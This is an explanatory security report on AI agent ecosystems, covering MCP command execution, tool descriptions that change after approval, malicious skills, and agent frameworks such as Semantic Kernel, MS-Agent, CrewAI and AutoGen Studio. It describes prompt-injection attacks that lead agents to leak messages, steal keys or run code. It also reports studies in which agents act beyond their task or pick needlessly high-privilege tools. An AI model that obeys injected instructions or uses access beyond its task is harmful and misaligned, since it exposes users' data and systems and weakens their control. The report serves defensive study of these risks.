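OX Security suggested that Anthropic change MCP's shared software. Developers could set the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list, or the SDK could refuse to run commands supplied by users unless the developer switched on an option whose name marked it as unsafe. ITPro quotes the researchers as saying, "Developers are not security engineers." They argue that tens of thousands of developers cannot all be expected to discover the problem themselves, and that one such change would protect every product built on the SDK.

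Anthropic declined and called the behavior expected. LangChain and the makers of FastMCP, another widely used MCP library, gave similar answers. The OX Security advisory also lists projects from Amazon and NVIDIA as having rejected its reports. Some maintainers replied that their product exists to let users run code. Others said they supply only the transport layer and that developers who build on it must secure their own applications. A few pointed out that the commands ran inside a sandbox. OX Security accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

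In a statement reproduced by ITPro, Anthropic gives the narrower reason that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change." This fits a coding agent that asks before editing its own settings file, but not a web service where the attacker fills in the form. Broader statements about Anthropic's position need some care because, according to the news article *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX Security, not Anthropic, described STDIO's behavior as a "secure default" and checking input as the developer's responsibility.

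The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats a server that the client has started as already able to run any code, and warns that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox." Anyone who wants a server to have fewer rights than the client must enforce that separation themselves. The policy still counts some STDIO vulnerability reports as in scope, such as those where an attacker can reach the faulty SDK code over a network transport.

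Abderrahmane Smimite, who works on a compliance tool with its own MCP server, agrees with the maintainers about where the fault lies. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite writes that the affected products are hosts, the applications that start tool servers, and that the flaw is letting untrusted input reach a function that trusts its caller. Smimite checked the compliance tool's server and found that it never starts another server, so an attacker has no definition to alter. Smimite still considers the problem serious because most people use MCP through such hosts.

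For a single-user desktop application, the maintainers have the better argument. The user owns the machine and chooses the server, and an MCP client has to start programs to use local servers. But this argument holds only if the user chose the server, which was not the case when a project's settings or injected text supplied the definition.

On a shared web service, the person who enters the definition does not own the computer that runs it, and that computer may hold other customers' data and the operator's credentials. Calling the behavior "expected" does not excuse it there. The application's maker can fix the problem without any change to MCP by limiting who may supply a definition and what it may contain, as LiteLLM did.

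So many teams made that mistake independently that adding an explicit "unsafe" option to the SDK seems worth the small inconvenience, since it would draw the attention of the developer and anyone reviewing the code. OX Security's claim of instant protection for everyone is less convincing. A general-purpose SDK has to permit programs such as Python, which run other code, and the researchers' own results with Flowise and Upsonic show that a list of permitted programs can fail. A list of complete definitions, including the arguments, would be stronger, but only the application's developer or operator knows what belongs on it.

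In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA assigns responsibility to both MCP's designers and its implementers, asking for clearer specifications and for better coding and validation. It describes MCP as flexible and underspecified at its release, and says that the protocol's security still depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees." Organizations using MCP today cannot wait for a clearer specification, so in practice the NSA's advice is to inspect each implementation.

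### Consent before a local server is installed

The MCP project had dealt with a related problem before OX Security published its research. Some desktop applications offer one-click installation, where a user clicks a link and the application adds the server defined in it, so whoever wrote the link also wrote the definition. Delimarsky (2025) warned in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that an application might run the command in that definition without showing it to the user.

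SEP-1024 is one of the numbered proposals through which the MCP project changes its specification. It requires an application with one-click installation to display the exact, complete command, including every argument, before running it. The application must warn that the operation may be dangerous, let the user cancel, and continue only if the user approves with a deliberate action, such as clicking a button. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had consent dialogs when Delimarsky wrote the proposal.

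The official MCP site now lists the proposal's status as "Final," meaning the project has adopted it. The requirements apply to the application's installation screen and leave the protocol's messages unchanged, so a server cannot tell from those messages whether the application asked the user. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, that an attacker can make a command look legitimate, and that developers may implement the dialog badly. A full command often shows only which package the application will download. To judge that package, the user would have to read its code or trust its publisher.

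The rules also wouldn't protect the shared web services in the OX research, because the consent dialog would be shown to the person who entered the definition, who may be the attacker.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official change list for the July 2026 version, contains no new consent rules for local servers and no limits on the commands a server definition may start. The main changes removed the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions. The new version therefore left the disagreement over STDIO as it was in April.

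The July version recommends that servers include their name and version in every result. This helps with logging and troubleshooting, but a malicious server could supply false ones. The project's Security Interest Group is working on the harder problem of verifying that a server is what it claims to be, including how to use signed statements and whose signatures a client should trust.

### When a tool server changes after approval

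SEP-1024 covers installation. Servers already installed keep working without a new prompt, and their behavior may change. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone approving the change. Users seldom hear about these changes, partly because many are ordinary improvements.

In a demonstration that the NSA describes, the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could exploit this. The company connected an agent to a legitimate server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server that offered a different tool. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then replaced the description after its second use. The model read the new description as part of its input and followed its instructions to disclose WhatsApp messages. The malicious server did not need access to WhatsApp because the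 agent already had it.

A review would have found nothing wrong with either server, because the malicious server's description was harmless at installation and the attack used the WhatsApp server as intended. To detect the attack, the user would have had to notice the later change to the malicious server's description or consider what the two servers could do together.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lets an application subscribe to notices that a server's tool list has changed, and it requires servers to state how long an application may rely on a stored copy of the list. However, the server sends these notices, so a malicious server can withhold them.

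Applications would be safer if they stored a fingerprint of the descriptions the user approved and asked again when they changed, much as Codex does with hooks. The July version also recommends that servers always return their tools in the same order to make caching more efficient, which would make the descriptions easier to compare too. Comparing descriptions would have caught the change in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it would miss a change to a server's code that left the description the same.

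Tool names can cause a similar problem. The NSA reports that some frameworks look up a tool by name in public registries or among local modules. If an attacker offers a tool with the same name as one the user approved, the framework may load the attacker's version instead. Applications can avoid this by recording which server each tool belongs to and refusing to substitute a tool from another server.

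### Skills and the code inside them

A skill's instructions come with a short description of when to use them. The framework loads this description first and reads the full instructions when a task seems to match, which keeps the model's input short even when a user has installed many skills. Any bundled scripts run only when the instructions call for them, and they run with the agent's permissions.

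*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill does. Its example is a December 2025 demonstration by the security research team Cato CTRL, in which a skill advertised for making GIFs downloaded and ran ransomware. Once the user had approved it as an image converter, the skill could read files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

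Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, to find out how common risky skills were. Both marketplaces gather skills from public repositories without mandatory security review. The researchers removed duplicates, very short entries, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132 for analysis.

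The detection system first ran two tools on each skill. A rule-based scanner searched the instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads credentials or sends data to an outside address. LLM-Guard, an open-source set of scanners, looked for problems such as prompt injection, hidden text and embedded secrets. At least one tool flagged 12,847 skills. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of these in full and judged whether the flagged pattern was dangerous in context. The system required more confidence to clear a skill that the rule-based scanner had flagged than to confirm the finding.

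The system flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%, as having at least one vulnerability, which the study defines to include malicious code, careless code and practices that might enable harm. Nearly half of the flagged skills had only low-severity problems, such as requesting more permissions than they needed or relying on other packages without specifying a version. Of all skills, 8.1% had medium-severity patterns whose intent was unclear, and 5.2% had high-severity patterns.

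Liu and colleagues manually reviewed the 87 skills they considered most dangerous and found clear signs of malice in 23. Either an attack or bad programming could explain how the others behaved. These results support a more cautious reading than the paper's statement that the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. In a separate pilot, they ran 25 skills that the system had flagged with high confidence, and 72% showed behavior that an attacker could exploit.

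The system also misclassified some skills. Two security researchers labeled 200 skills without seeing its results, with a third helping to settle disagreements, and judged 63 to be vulnerable. The system missed 11 of those and wrongly flagged eight others, four of which were legitimate security tools that need access to sensitive files. The skills it missed included some that described a harmful action in innocent terms and some with code that ran only under certain conditions. Claude's verdicts also varied somewhat between repeated tests and when the prompt was reworded. After accounting for these errors, the researchers estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are vulnerable.

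Other errors are harder to quantify. About 17% of the skills originally collected had been deleted from their repositories, and malicious skills may have been especially common among them. The sample also dates from about two months after Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code, so the rate may be quite different a year later. A marketplace listing also doesn't show that anyone installed the skill. The paper describes the 26.1% as skills with "patterns warranting review."

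The study found vulnerabilities in 40.6% of skills with bundled scripts and 24.2% of skills with instructions alone. It reports an odds ratio of 2.12, which here corresponds to a probability about 1.7 times as high. Scripts give a skill more ways to cause harm, but they also give a pattern-based scanner more material to search, and the comparison does not separate these effects. Choosing only skills without scripts would still leave much of the risk in place, because an agent can write and run commands from written instructions.

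The study also reports that 44.5% of larger skills were vulnerable, compared with 27.3% of smaller ones. Both rates are above the overall rate of 26.1%, which is impossible if the two groups make up the full collection, so this finding deserves less weight than the one about scripts.

### What marketplaces check

Most users find tool servers and skills through a marketplace, and may take a listing as a sign that someone has checked the code. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that OX Security submitted a malicious MCP server to 11 marketplaces and that nine accepted it without review. The company names only GitHub's managed registry as having blocked the submission, and does not give the outcome for the remaining marketplace. The test used a single server and did not measure how many people would have installed it, but it shows that a listing in most of these marketplaces was no evidence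 of a security check.

GitHub's result shows that a marketplace can stop at least some malicious submissions. OX Security recommends that companies keep a list of approved registries and block the rest. The NSA recommends that organizations apply their strictest code review to MCP servers and offer the approved ones to staff through an internal registry. It also advises choosing actively maintained projects, since the developers of many popular MCP servers have stopped maintaining them.

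Automated scanning makes it practical to review thousands of packages, but the test by Liu and colleagues showed that it misses some dangerous ones. An attacker who knows the scanner's rules can also write code that evades them. Without a review, users have only weak signs of whether a package is safe. For example, skills updated in the past 90 days were no less likely to be vulnerable than neglected ones, perhaps because developers mostly use updates to add features.

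A digital signature lets a user confirm that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. This would expose a tampered copy, or an imitation that claimed to come from a well-known publisher. It would not show that the code is safe, because the publisher may have written unsafe code, or an attacker may have stolen the publisher's signing credentials and used them to sign malware. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) includes missing integrity checks and supply-chain failures among its categories of threats to MCP.

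The NSA also recommends signing MCP messages. Signing protects messages from alteration between client and server, but a malicious server can sign its messages too.

Version pinning means naming the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest one. A local server definition often names a launcher that downloads and runs a package. Without a pinned version, the code that runs next month may differ from the code someone reviewed today, even if the definition has not changed. Pinning keeps the reviewed version in place, and checking the package against a recorded hash can confirm that its contents are the same.

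Pinning a version protects only the code that the pin covers. A package may depend on other packages that have no fixed version, which was the most common problem in a categorized sample of 1,218 skills that Liu and colleagues examined. In the same sample, 67 skills downloaded and ran scripts from the internet, and pinning the skill's version does not control those scripts. A user cannot pin a remote MCP server, because its operator can replace the code at any time. Pinning also blocks security fixes until someone updates the version. The NSA therefore advises organizations to keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool they run, with its version, patch history and known problems, so that they can find the affected copies when a vulnerability becomes public.

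## Tool parameters that the framework treats as safe

An outsider can still run code even if a team reviews every tool server and skill it installs, because the model chooses the parameters of each tool call while the agent is working. A reviewer can see that a tool searches for hotels by city, but not what the model will enter as the city or what text will lead it to enter that.

In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The company's researchers built a small agent that finds hotels to demonstrate one of them. In normal operation, the agent takes a parameter from a sentence and passes it to a running program.

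### The path of a parameter

Suppose a user types "Find hotels in Paris." The model calls the search tool with one parameter, the city, set to "Paris". The framework passes this value to the tool's code, which builds a filter that keeps only hotels in Paris. The tool then ranks those hotels by how closely their descriptions match the request.

In this example the user supplied the city, but the model can take a parameter from anything in its message list. If it has just read an email about a trip, the city may come from whoever wrote the email.

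When the framework parses a tool call, it can confirm that the tool exists and that each parameter has the right type, such as text or a number. It can then apply its permission rules. A harmful value can pass both checks. A city parameter, for example, only has to be text, and an approved search tool stays approved whatever text it receives.

Whether a value is dangerous depends on the code that receives it. A program can safely compare almost any text with the city names in a database, but the same text may do damage if the program runs it as a command. A valid file path may lead outside the folder that a tool should use, and a valid web address may belong to a private service inside a company's network. The most important check therefore comes just before the value is used, in code written for that specific use.

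### A search value that ran as code

The hotel agent kept its data in Semantic Kernel's In-Memory Vector Store, which holds searchable records in the program's own memory. To filter the records by city, the store inserted the model's value into a line of Python and ran that line. It did not ensure that Python would treat the value only as data. Even an innocent value such as L'Aquila could have caused trouble, because Python also uses the apostrophe to mark the end of a piece of text. Someone who could influence the value could deliberately make the line do something other than filter hotels. This flaw is CVE-2026-26030.

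Semantic Kernel's developers had added three protections against this danger. The component accepted only a single Python expression, not a full program. It checked the expression against a list of forbidden terms and ran it without Python's standard built-in functions.

Microsoft's researchers got past all three safeguards. Harmful code can be written as a single expression, so the restriction on form did not exclude it. The list of forbidden terms was incomplete, and Python has other ways to reach the abilities that the developers had removed. In the demonstration, one prompt opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, without a malicious attachment or a browser flaw.

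An application was vulnerable if it used a Python version of Semantic Kernel earlier than 1.39.4 and its search tool relied on the in-memory store's filter with the default configuration. The attacker also needed some way to influence what the agent read. The February 19 GitHub advisory *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) recommends upgrading to at least 1.39.4 or, as a workaround, not using the in-memory store in production.

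Microsoft's *GitHub* (2026), the company's catalogue entry for the flaw, rates its severity at 9.9. In March the entry listed no known attacks and rated attacks as unlikely. It describes an attacker who sends a filter directly to an application that accepts filters from its users, and it does not mention a language model. An attacker can therefore exploit the flaw in such an application without manipulating a model. The entry is inconsistent about whether the attacker needs an account.

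The fix in version 1.39.4 has four layers. The component now allows only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic and fixed values. Expressions can call only functions on a safe list, and the only standalone name they can use is the one for the record being examined. The component also still blocks a list of forbidden attributes, but a gap in that list matters less because expressions must also meet the other three restrictions.

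### A file function exposed by mistake

The other flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved a tool that lets an agent write and run Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, separate from the machine that hosts the agent. Semantic Kernel has helper functions that move files in and out of the sandbox, and these functions run on the host.

In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, a developer had labeled the download function as a tool the model could call, which Microsoft describes as an accident. The model could then choose all of the function's parameters, including where on the host to save the file, and the function did not check that location. An attacker who could influence the model could therefore write a file of their choosing anywhere the agent's process had permission to write. Microsoft says this could lead to full remote code execution on the host.

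The sandbox's isolation still worked in that code inside it could not reach outside on its own, but the agent's own software transferred the file. A product description that promises sandboxed code execution may be accurate and still omit the functions that run outside the sandbox with the host's full permissions.

The upload function had a related weakness. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could have copied private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox. This affected both the Python and .NET versions.

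MITRE's official catalogue record, *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), rates the severity of CVE-2026-25592 at 10, the maximum. It also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cyber security agency, which had found no exploitation by February 9, three days after publication.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in .NET version 1.71.0. It removed the label, so the model can no longer see or call the download function. It also added a check on file locations for developers who call the function from their own code. Microsoft describes the equivalent protection for uploads as "opt-in," so developers who use uploads need to switch it on after upgrading.

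GitHub's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) also lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected, while Microsoft's account lists only .NET versions. The upload weakness may explain the difference. Python version 1.39.4, which fixes the search flaw, is also outside that range.

For teams that could not upgrade immediately, GitHub's advisory recommends a function invocation filter. A developer adds this code to Semantic Kernel, and it runs after the model requests a function but before the function starts. The filter can check the requested file location against a list of permitted ones and block the call if the location is not on the list. It works regardless of what the model has read, because it checks the parameter itself.

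### Three rules for designing tools

Frameworks should allow known-safe forms rather than block dangerous terms. A list of forbidden terms protects a program only if its developers have thought of every dangerous term. An oversight in a list of permitted forms usually makes the program reject something harmless, and a developer can extend the list when a user complains. The list of permitted forms still has to be narrow, as the cases of Flowise and Upsonic showed.

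The hotel search could have avoided the problem by comparing each record's city with the requested one, without turning the value into Python code. Semantic Kernel's filters are more flexible and need some way to express conditions. Other frameworks have also had trouble with filters. In April 2026, Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) reported that several parts of Spring AI, a framework for Java developers, did not properly separate filter values from the surrounding database query. If an application passed users' input into the filter, an outsider could change the query. Versions 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 fixed this.

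A file path can contain steps that lead out of the folder where it seems to begin. Semantic Kernel's repaired download function therefore works out the full path before checking whether it lies in a permitted folder. A check on the original text may approve a path that ends somewhere else. Developers can go further and let the model choose only the file's name while their own code sets the folder, but they still have to check the name.

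Teams should not expose internal functions as tools. The download function was reasonable as a helper for developers, who would choose the location themselves, but it became dangerous when the model could choose the location. A single label made the function a tool, and a reviewer reading a long code change could easily miss that label. A team should therefore have an automated test that lists every tool the framework offers the model and fails when an unexpected one appears.

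### MS-Agent's list of forbidden commands

CVE-2026-2256, a more direct version of the search flaw, was in the Shell tool of MS-Agent, an open-source framework from ModelScope. The tool runs operating system commands that the model requests. According to CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), it checked each command against a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker could write commands that the list did not catch. The agent only had to process material from the attacker, such as a document it was summarizing, for the command to run with all the privileges of the MS-Agent process.

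SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in MS-Agent AI Framework Can Allow Full System Compromise* reports that the researcher Itamar Yochpaz found the flaw in MS-Agent 1.5.2, which ran six layers of validation before each command. They gave little protection because the shell, which runs the command, could interpret the text differently from the code that checked it.

A shell tool is harder to fix than a hotel search because it has to run commands, while a hotel search never needs to run the city name as code. The CERT Coordination Center recommends a strict list of permitted commands and stronger isolation. A short list makes the tool less useful, so an agent that needs general shell access has to rely more on isolation.

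It is unclear whether MS-Agent has been patched. The vendor, ModelScope, did not respond to CERT Coordination Center, which knew of no patch in March. Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting ms-agent package* (2026) advises upgrading to version 1.6.0 or later. PyPA's *MS-Agent vulnerable to Command Injection* (2026), a July entry in the Python community's vulnerability database, lists 1.6.0rc1, a test version of 1.6.0, as the last affected version but does not name a fixed one. The entries are compatible, but neither explains what changed in 1.6.0. Until ModelScope confirms a fix, users should upgrade and still treat the Shell tool as unsafe with content from untrusted sources.

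The severity scores are also hard to reconcile. PyPA's entry rates the MS-Agent flaw at 6.5, on the assumption that an attacker could do only limited damage to confidentiality and integrity. But the CERT Coordination Center says an attacker could run any command, change system files and steal data. The Semantic Kernel search flaw was rated 9.9 for much the same consequence. A company that patches in order of severity would fix MS-Agent much later than Semantic Kernel.

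### CrewAI's fallback to a weaker sandbox

CrewAI is a framework for building teams of agents. Its Code Interpreter Tool was supposed to run Python inside Docker, which isolates programs in containers, but it switched to a weaker sandbox written in Python when Docker was unavailable. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) describes four flaws, two of which involve this fallback.

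| Flaw | Cause | Where the fault lay | Repair |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| CVE-2026-2275 | The weaker sandbox did not block a module that let code escape from it | The tool | CrewAI removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2287 | CrewAI continued in the weaker sandbox if Docker stopped running | A default setting | CrewAI removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool that loads data files accepted any path on the server | Mainly the tool | A shared check on file paths |
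| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools accepted any web address, including internal ones | Mainly the tools | A shared check on web addresses |

The CERT Coordination Center attributes the last three flaws to poor default configuration. That description fits the Docker fallback, but the other two flaws come from tools that did not check a path or an address, and a developer could not have prevented them by choosing a better setting.

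CrewAI replied that its tool did check for Docker before every run and that its documentation described the fallback. It acknowledged that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout and not notice the switch to the fallback. A safer default is to fail closed, refusing to run the code when the intended protection is missing. The user then gets an error and can restart Docker.

CrewAI first planned to add the missing module to its list of forbidden modules and to consider an option to fail closed. It later removed the tool and told developers to use external sandboxes. CrewAI's release history lists the removal under version 1.14.0, along with new checks on paths and web addresses. In a statement dated May 20, 2026, the company said that current releases fix all four flaws. CERT Coordination Center added that statement to its note but left an older sentence in the main text saying that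 no complete patch existed.

CrewAI now applies its shared checks in more than 20 tools, which is easier to maintain than a separate check in each. The address check blocks private and internal destinations instead of permitting only known websites. This departs from the rule about allowing known-safe forms, but a search tool limited to a few approved sites would be of little use for general research. CrewAI also provides an environment setting that turns off protection against unsafe paths, so an administrator should check that this setting has not been left on.

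A fifth CrewAI flaw was catalogued months after CrewAI released a fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026), published on August 27, describes a file-writing tool in which a filename could lead outside the intended folder and allow an attacker to run code. CrewAI's release history includes a fix for this tool in version 1.11.1, which came out before the May statement. The entry lists versions up to 1.10.2rc1 as affected, but users of 1.11.0 should also upgrade because the fix arrived in 1.11.1.

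### AutoJack and the local control interface

In June, Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's interface for prototyping multi-agent systems. If an agent on the same machine opened a malicious web page, the page could make AutoGen Studio start a program under the developer's account. The flaw was in how AutoGen Studio controlled access to the local service it used to start tool servers.

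That service accepted connections only if they appeared to come from the same machine. This is a common way to keep outside websites away from a developer's local tools, but a browsing agent and the code in any page it opens also run on the developer's machine. The service did not require a login, even if the developer had turned on authentication for the rest of AutoGen Studio, and it took the name of the program to run directly from the request.

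Microsoft's fix keeps the program's details on the server and gives the requester a one-time identifier for them. The service rejects unknown identifiers and now applies the normal login check to connections. The changes Microsoft lists do not limit which programs a logged-in user can start. Microsoft separately advises developers of similar software to allow only certain programs to run as tool servers, which recalls the disagreement over MCP's STDIO transport.

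Microsoft wrote that the vulnerable service had never been part of a release on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) inspected the packages and found it in two test releases, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. An ordinary installation was safe because it provided the stable version, 0.4.2.2, which did not include the service. Anyone who had installed a test release was exposed and had to install the current code from GitHub, because PyPI had no repaired version as of June. Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reported any attacks outside Microsoft's own tests.

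### How far a model's own resistance helps

Microsoft concludes from the Semantic Kernel flaws that "your LLM [large language model] is not a security boundary." A security boundary has to enforce its rule on everything that crosses it. Microsoft says developers should treat any parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

Developers increasingly train models to recognize and refuse injected instructions, which offers some protection. In Microsoft's demonstrations of both Semantic Kernel flaws, the attack worked only if the model made the harmful tool call. A model that recognized the hotel request as an attack would have protected even an unpatched application. Microsoft also recommends filtering the model's input for malicious intent and monitoring the host for suspicious behavior, such as an agent process that suddenly opens a command line.

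The 2026 demonstrations only partly test this reply. The hotel agent used a model running locally, and Microsoft showed that one prompt succeeded but did not report how often it failed or compare different models. The result proves that the attack was possible, but the most resistant models of 2026 may well have refused that prompt.

AutoJack is stronger evidence for Microsoft's position because the attack would work even if the model behaved perfectly. In the test, a user gave a web address to an agent built to summarize pages, and the agent opened it. The model had no suspicious instruction to refuse. The page's code then contacted AutoGen Studio without going through the model. Microsoft says Prompt Shields, its product for detecting prompt injection, may catch text that steers an agent to a malicious page but does not intercept the code that runs once the page is open.

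Where the attack does depend on the model, a lower success rate reduces the risk without removing it. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If training reduces the rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%. Making 1,000 attempts is not difficult for someone emailing an agent that reads a company's public inbox.

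Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. A model that refuses a certain wording once may refuse it every time. But an attacker can change the wording after each failure, and can practice in private if the framework and the model are both available to download. A published success rate is an average over the attacks the testers chose, but an attacker needs only one that works. The rate may also change when a company switches to a cheaper model, even if the rest of its application stays the same.

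Ordinary code can also fail, as Semantic Kernel's list of forbidden terms and MS-Agent's six layers did, but developers can find the exact mistake, correct it and test that the same input no longer works. A correct path check blocks access to every location outside the permitted folder, whatever text led the model to request it. Training a model to refuse one attack does not give the same assurance that it will refuse another that is worded differently.

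A model's resistance to injected instructions is most valuable where no check on a parameter can help. For example, an injected instruction might lead an agent to email a confidential report to a stranger, using a valid address, a file in a permitted folder and an email tool that works as intended. Only the model, or a person who reviews the message, might detect that the user never wanted to send it. If neither does, the email will go out only if the agent has permission to read the report and to email people outside the company.

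## Permissions wider than the task, and agents that can change their own settings

The permission to read a confidential report or to email an outsider may not appear anywhere in an agent's tool list. It can also come from the account that runs the agent, a password stored on the machine or a network the machine belongs to. Effective authority is everything the agent's process can in fact do. It is the union of what the agent's tools allow and what any credential, file or network within the process's reach allows:

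effective authority = tools ∪ credentials ∪ files ∪ network

An agent can take an action if any one route allows it, so removing a tool reduces the agent's authority only if no other route leads to the same action. Tracing these routes can reveal more of them, since a readable file may contain a password for a server that stores further passwords.

Suppose a company runs an agent on a build server to explain why tests fail. The agent has two tools, one that reads project files and one that runs the project's tests. The server also publishes the company's software and shares a network with the customer database.

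| Source of authority | What the agent's process can do |
| :- | :- |
| File-reading tool | Read the project's files |
| Test tool | Run any program that the test script starts |
| Publishing token in the server's environment | Release a new version of the company's software |
| Database that accepts any connection from the server's network | Read and change customer records |

The programs that a test starts inherit the server's environment and network access, so the test tool also gives the agent access to the token and the database, neither of which the task needs. From the tool list alone, the agent appears able to change hardly anything.

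*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, Microsoft, 2026) calls this inherited access "ambient authority." It describes an agent as a model plus its tools, execution environment and privileges. Risk arises when the agent has more privileges than the task requires and tool calls pass them on, especially if untrusted text influences those calls.

### Harm without a software defect

Goel assumes that all the infrastructure works as designed and that the agent is not malicious but can make mistakes. In one scenario, a coding agent needs a shell to analyze repositories, run tests and write documentation. Its container also holds API keys in environment variables and can reach the company's internal services.

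An outsider adds instructions to a repository's introductory file, presenting some shell commands as part of the analysis. The agent runs the commands, which inherit the keys and send them in requests to the outsider's server. There is no bug to patch in the shell, the container or the network. The company could have prevented the theft by keeping the keys out of the container, since the agent didn't need them to analyze the repository.

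In another of Goel's scenarios, an agent in a well-isolated container can start jobs on a build system. Those jobs run elsewhere, with production credentials and permission to deploy software. The isolation limits what the agent can do directly but not what it can make the build system do, so the agent's effective authority includes that of the jobs.

Goel tested four such risks with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with tools for reading and writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting build jobs. Without protections, the agent acted beyond its task in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the risk. The rate was lowest for using the shell when the file tools would have been enough. It was 100% in both scenarios in which commands or build scripts exposed secrets.

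Each percentage comes from only ten runs, so the 40% is four runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 74%. Goel also designed the scenarios to expose these risks. The experiment shows that such behavior is easy to produce, but it doesn't measure how common it is in companies that use agents.

A permission can also allow more than its name suggests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, reports that Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but mistakenly let one common network-testing command run without approval. Injected text could cause the agent to use that command to send out secrets such as API keys.

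### Blanket access to GitHub repositories

Even an informed user may have to grant more access than a task needs. In the earlier GitHub case, the NSA explains that connecting the GitHub MCP server could give its tools read and write access to all the user's repositories, private and public. The user could not limit the grant to particular repositories or operations.

A developer might connect the server to ask about one public project, which requires read access to one repository. The token would also let the agent read the employer's private code and publish. If the agent then copied private text into a public repository, GitHub would have no reason to refuse either the read or the write, because the token allows both. Checking each request separately would not detect the harm, which comes from combining them.

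In its May 2026 paper, the NSA links such problems to gaps in MCP. At the time, the protocol had no way for a client and server to exchange role-based permissions when they connected, which made limits between tasks hard to enforce. Authorization was optional, and the core specification did not require servers to expire tokens or replace them regularly, so a token issued for one afternoon's work could remain usable long afterwards.

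Many MCP applications ask the user to approve individual actions as well as the initial connection, but some do not support approving individual actions. An approval prompt for the final write would help only if the user recognized the text as private. A prompt that showed only the name of the public repository and the type of action would look normal.

### How often agents choose a needlessly powerful tool

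In these cases, the agent's access is misused through an outsider's text or a malicious tool. An agent may also use broader permissions than it needs while carrying out an ordinary request. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in eight areas, including coding, healthcare and government.

Each task gives the agent a request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. In one example, a user asks the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent can use the normal enrollment tools or an administrative tool that bypasses the usual checks.

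Any of the six tools can complete the task alone, so the agent never needs a more powerful one. Two language models judged whether each tool was sufficient. Two people then reviewed the tasks that passed, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The requests do not mention security, and the tool descriptions avoid words such as "safe" and "dangerous" that might influence the choice.

The researchers also made the first call to each lower-privilege tool fail with a temporary error, such as a service being briefly unavailable. A second call to the same tool succeeded, while the higher-privilege tools worked on the first call. Each agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a violation if it used a higher-privilege tool before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

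Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The overall rates in the table combine the study's five types of risk. The other two columns show two of those types, in which an agent uses administrator-level rights or affects more people or systems than the request requires.

| Model | All tasks | Administrator-level rights | Wider scope |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 37.4% |
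| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

GPT-5.2 usually chose a higher-privilege tool only after calls to lower-privilege tools had failed. It chose one immediately in five tasks, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If the lower-privilege tools had worked the first time, GPT-5.2 would probably have finished the other 48 tasks without a higher-privilege tool, and its rate of choosing such tools would have been about 1% instead of nearly 10%. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in several other models.

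Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures reduce an agent's confidence in the weaker tools, but their experiment does not test that explanation. The standard instructions told agents that they could retry a failed tool or try another, and did not mention privileges. An agent that switched tools after each error could therefore reach a powerful one without preferring power. The researchers also tested instructions and further training as remedies, and training worked better.

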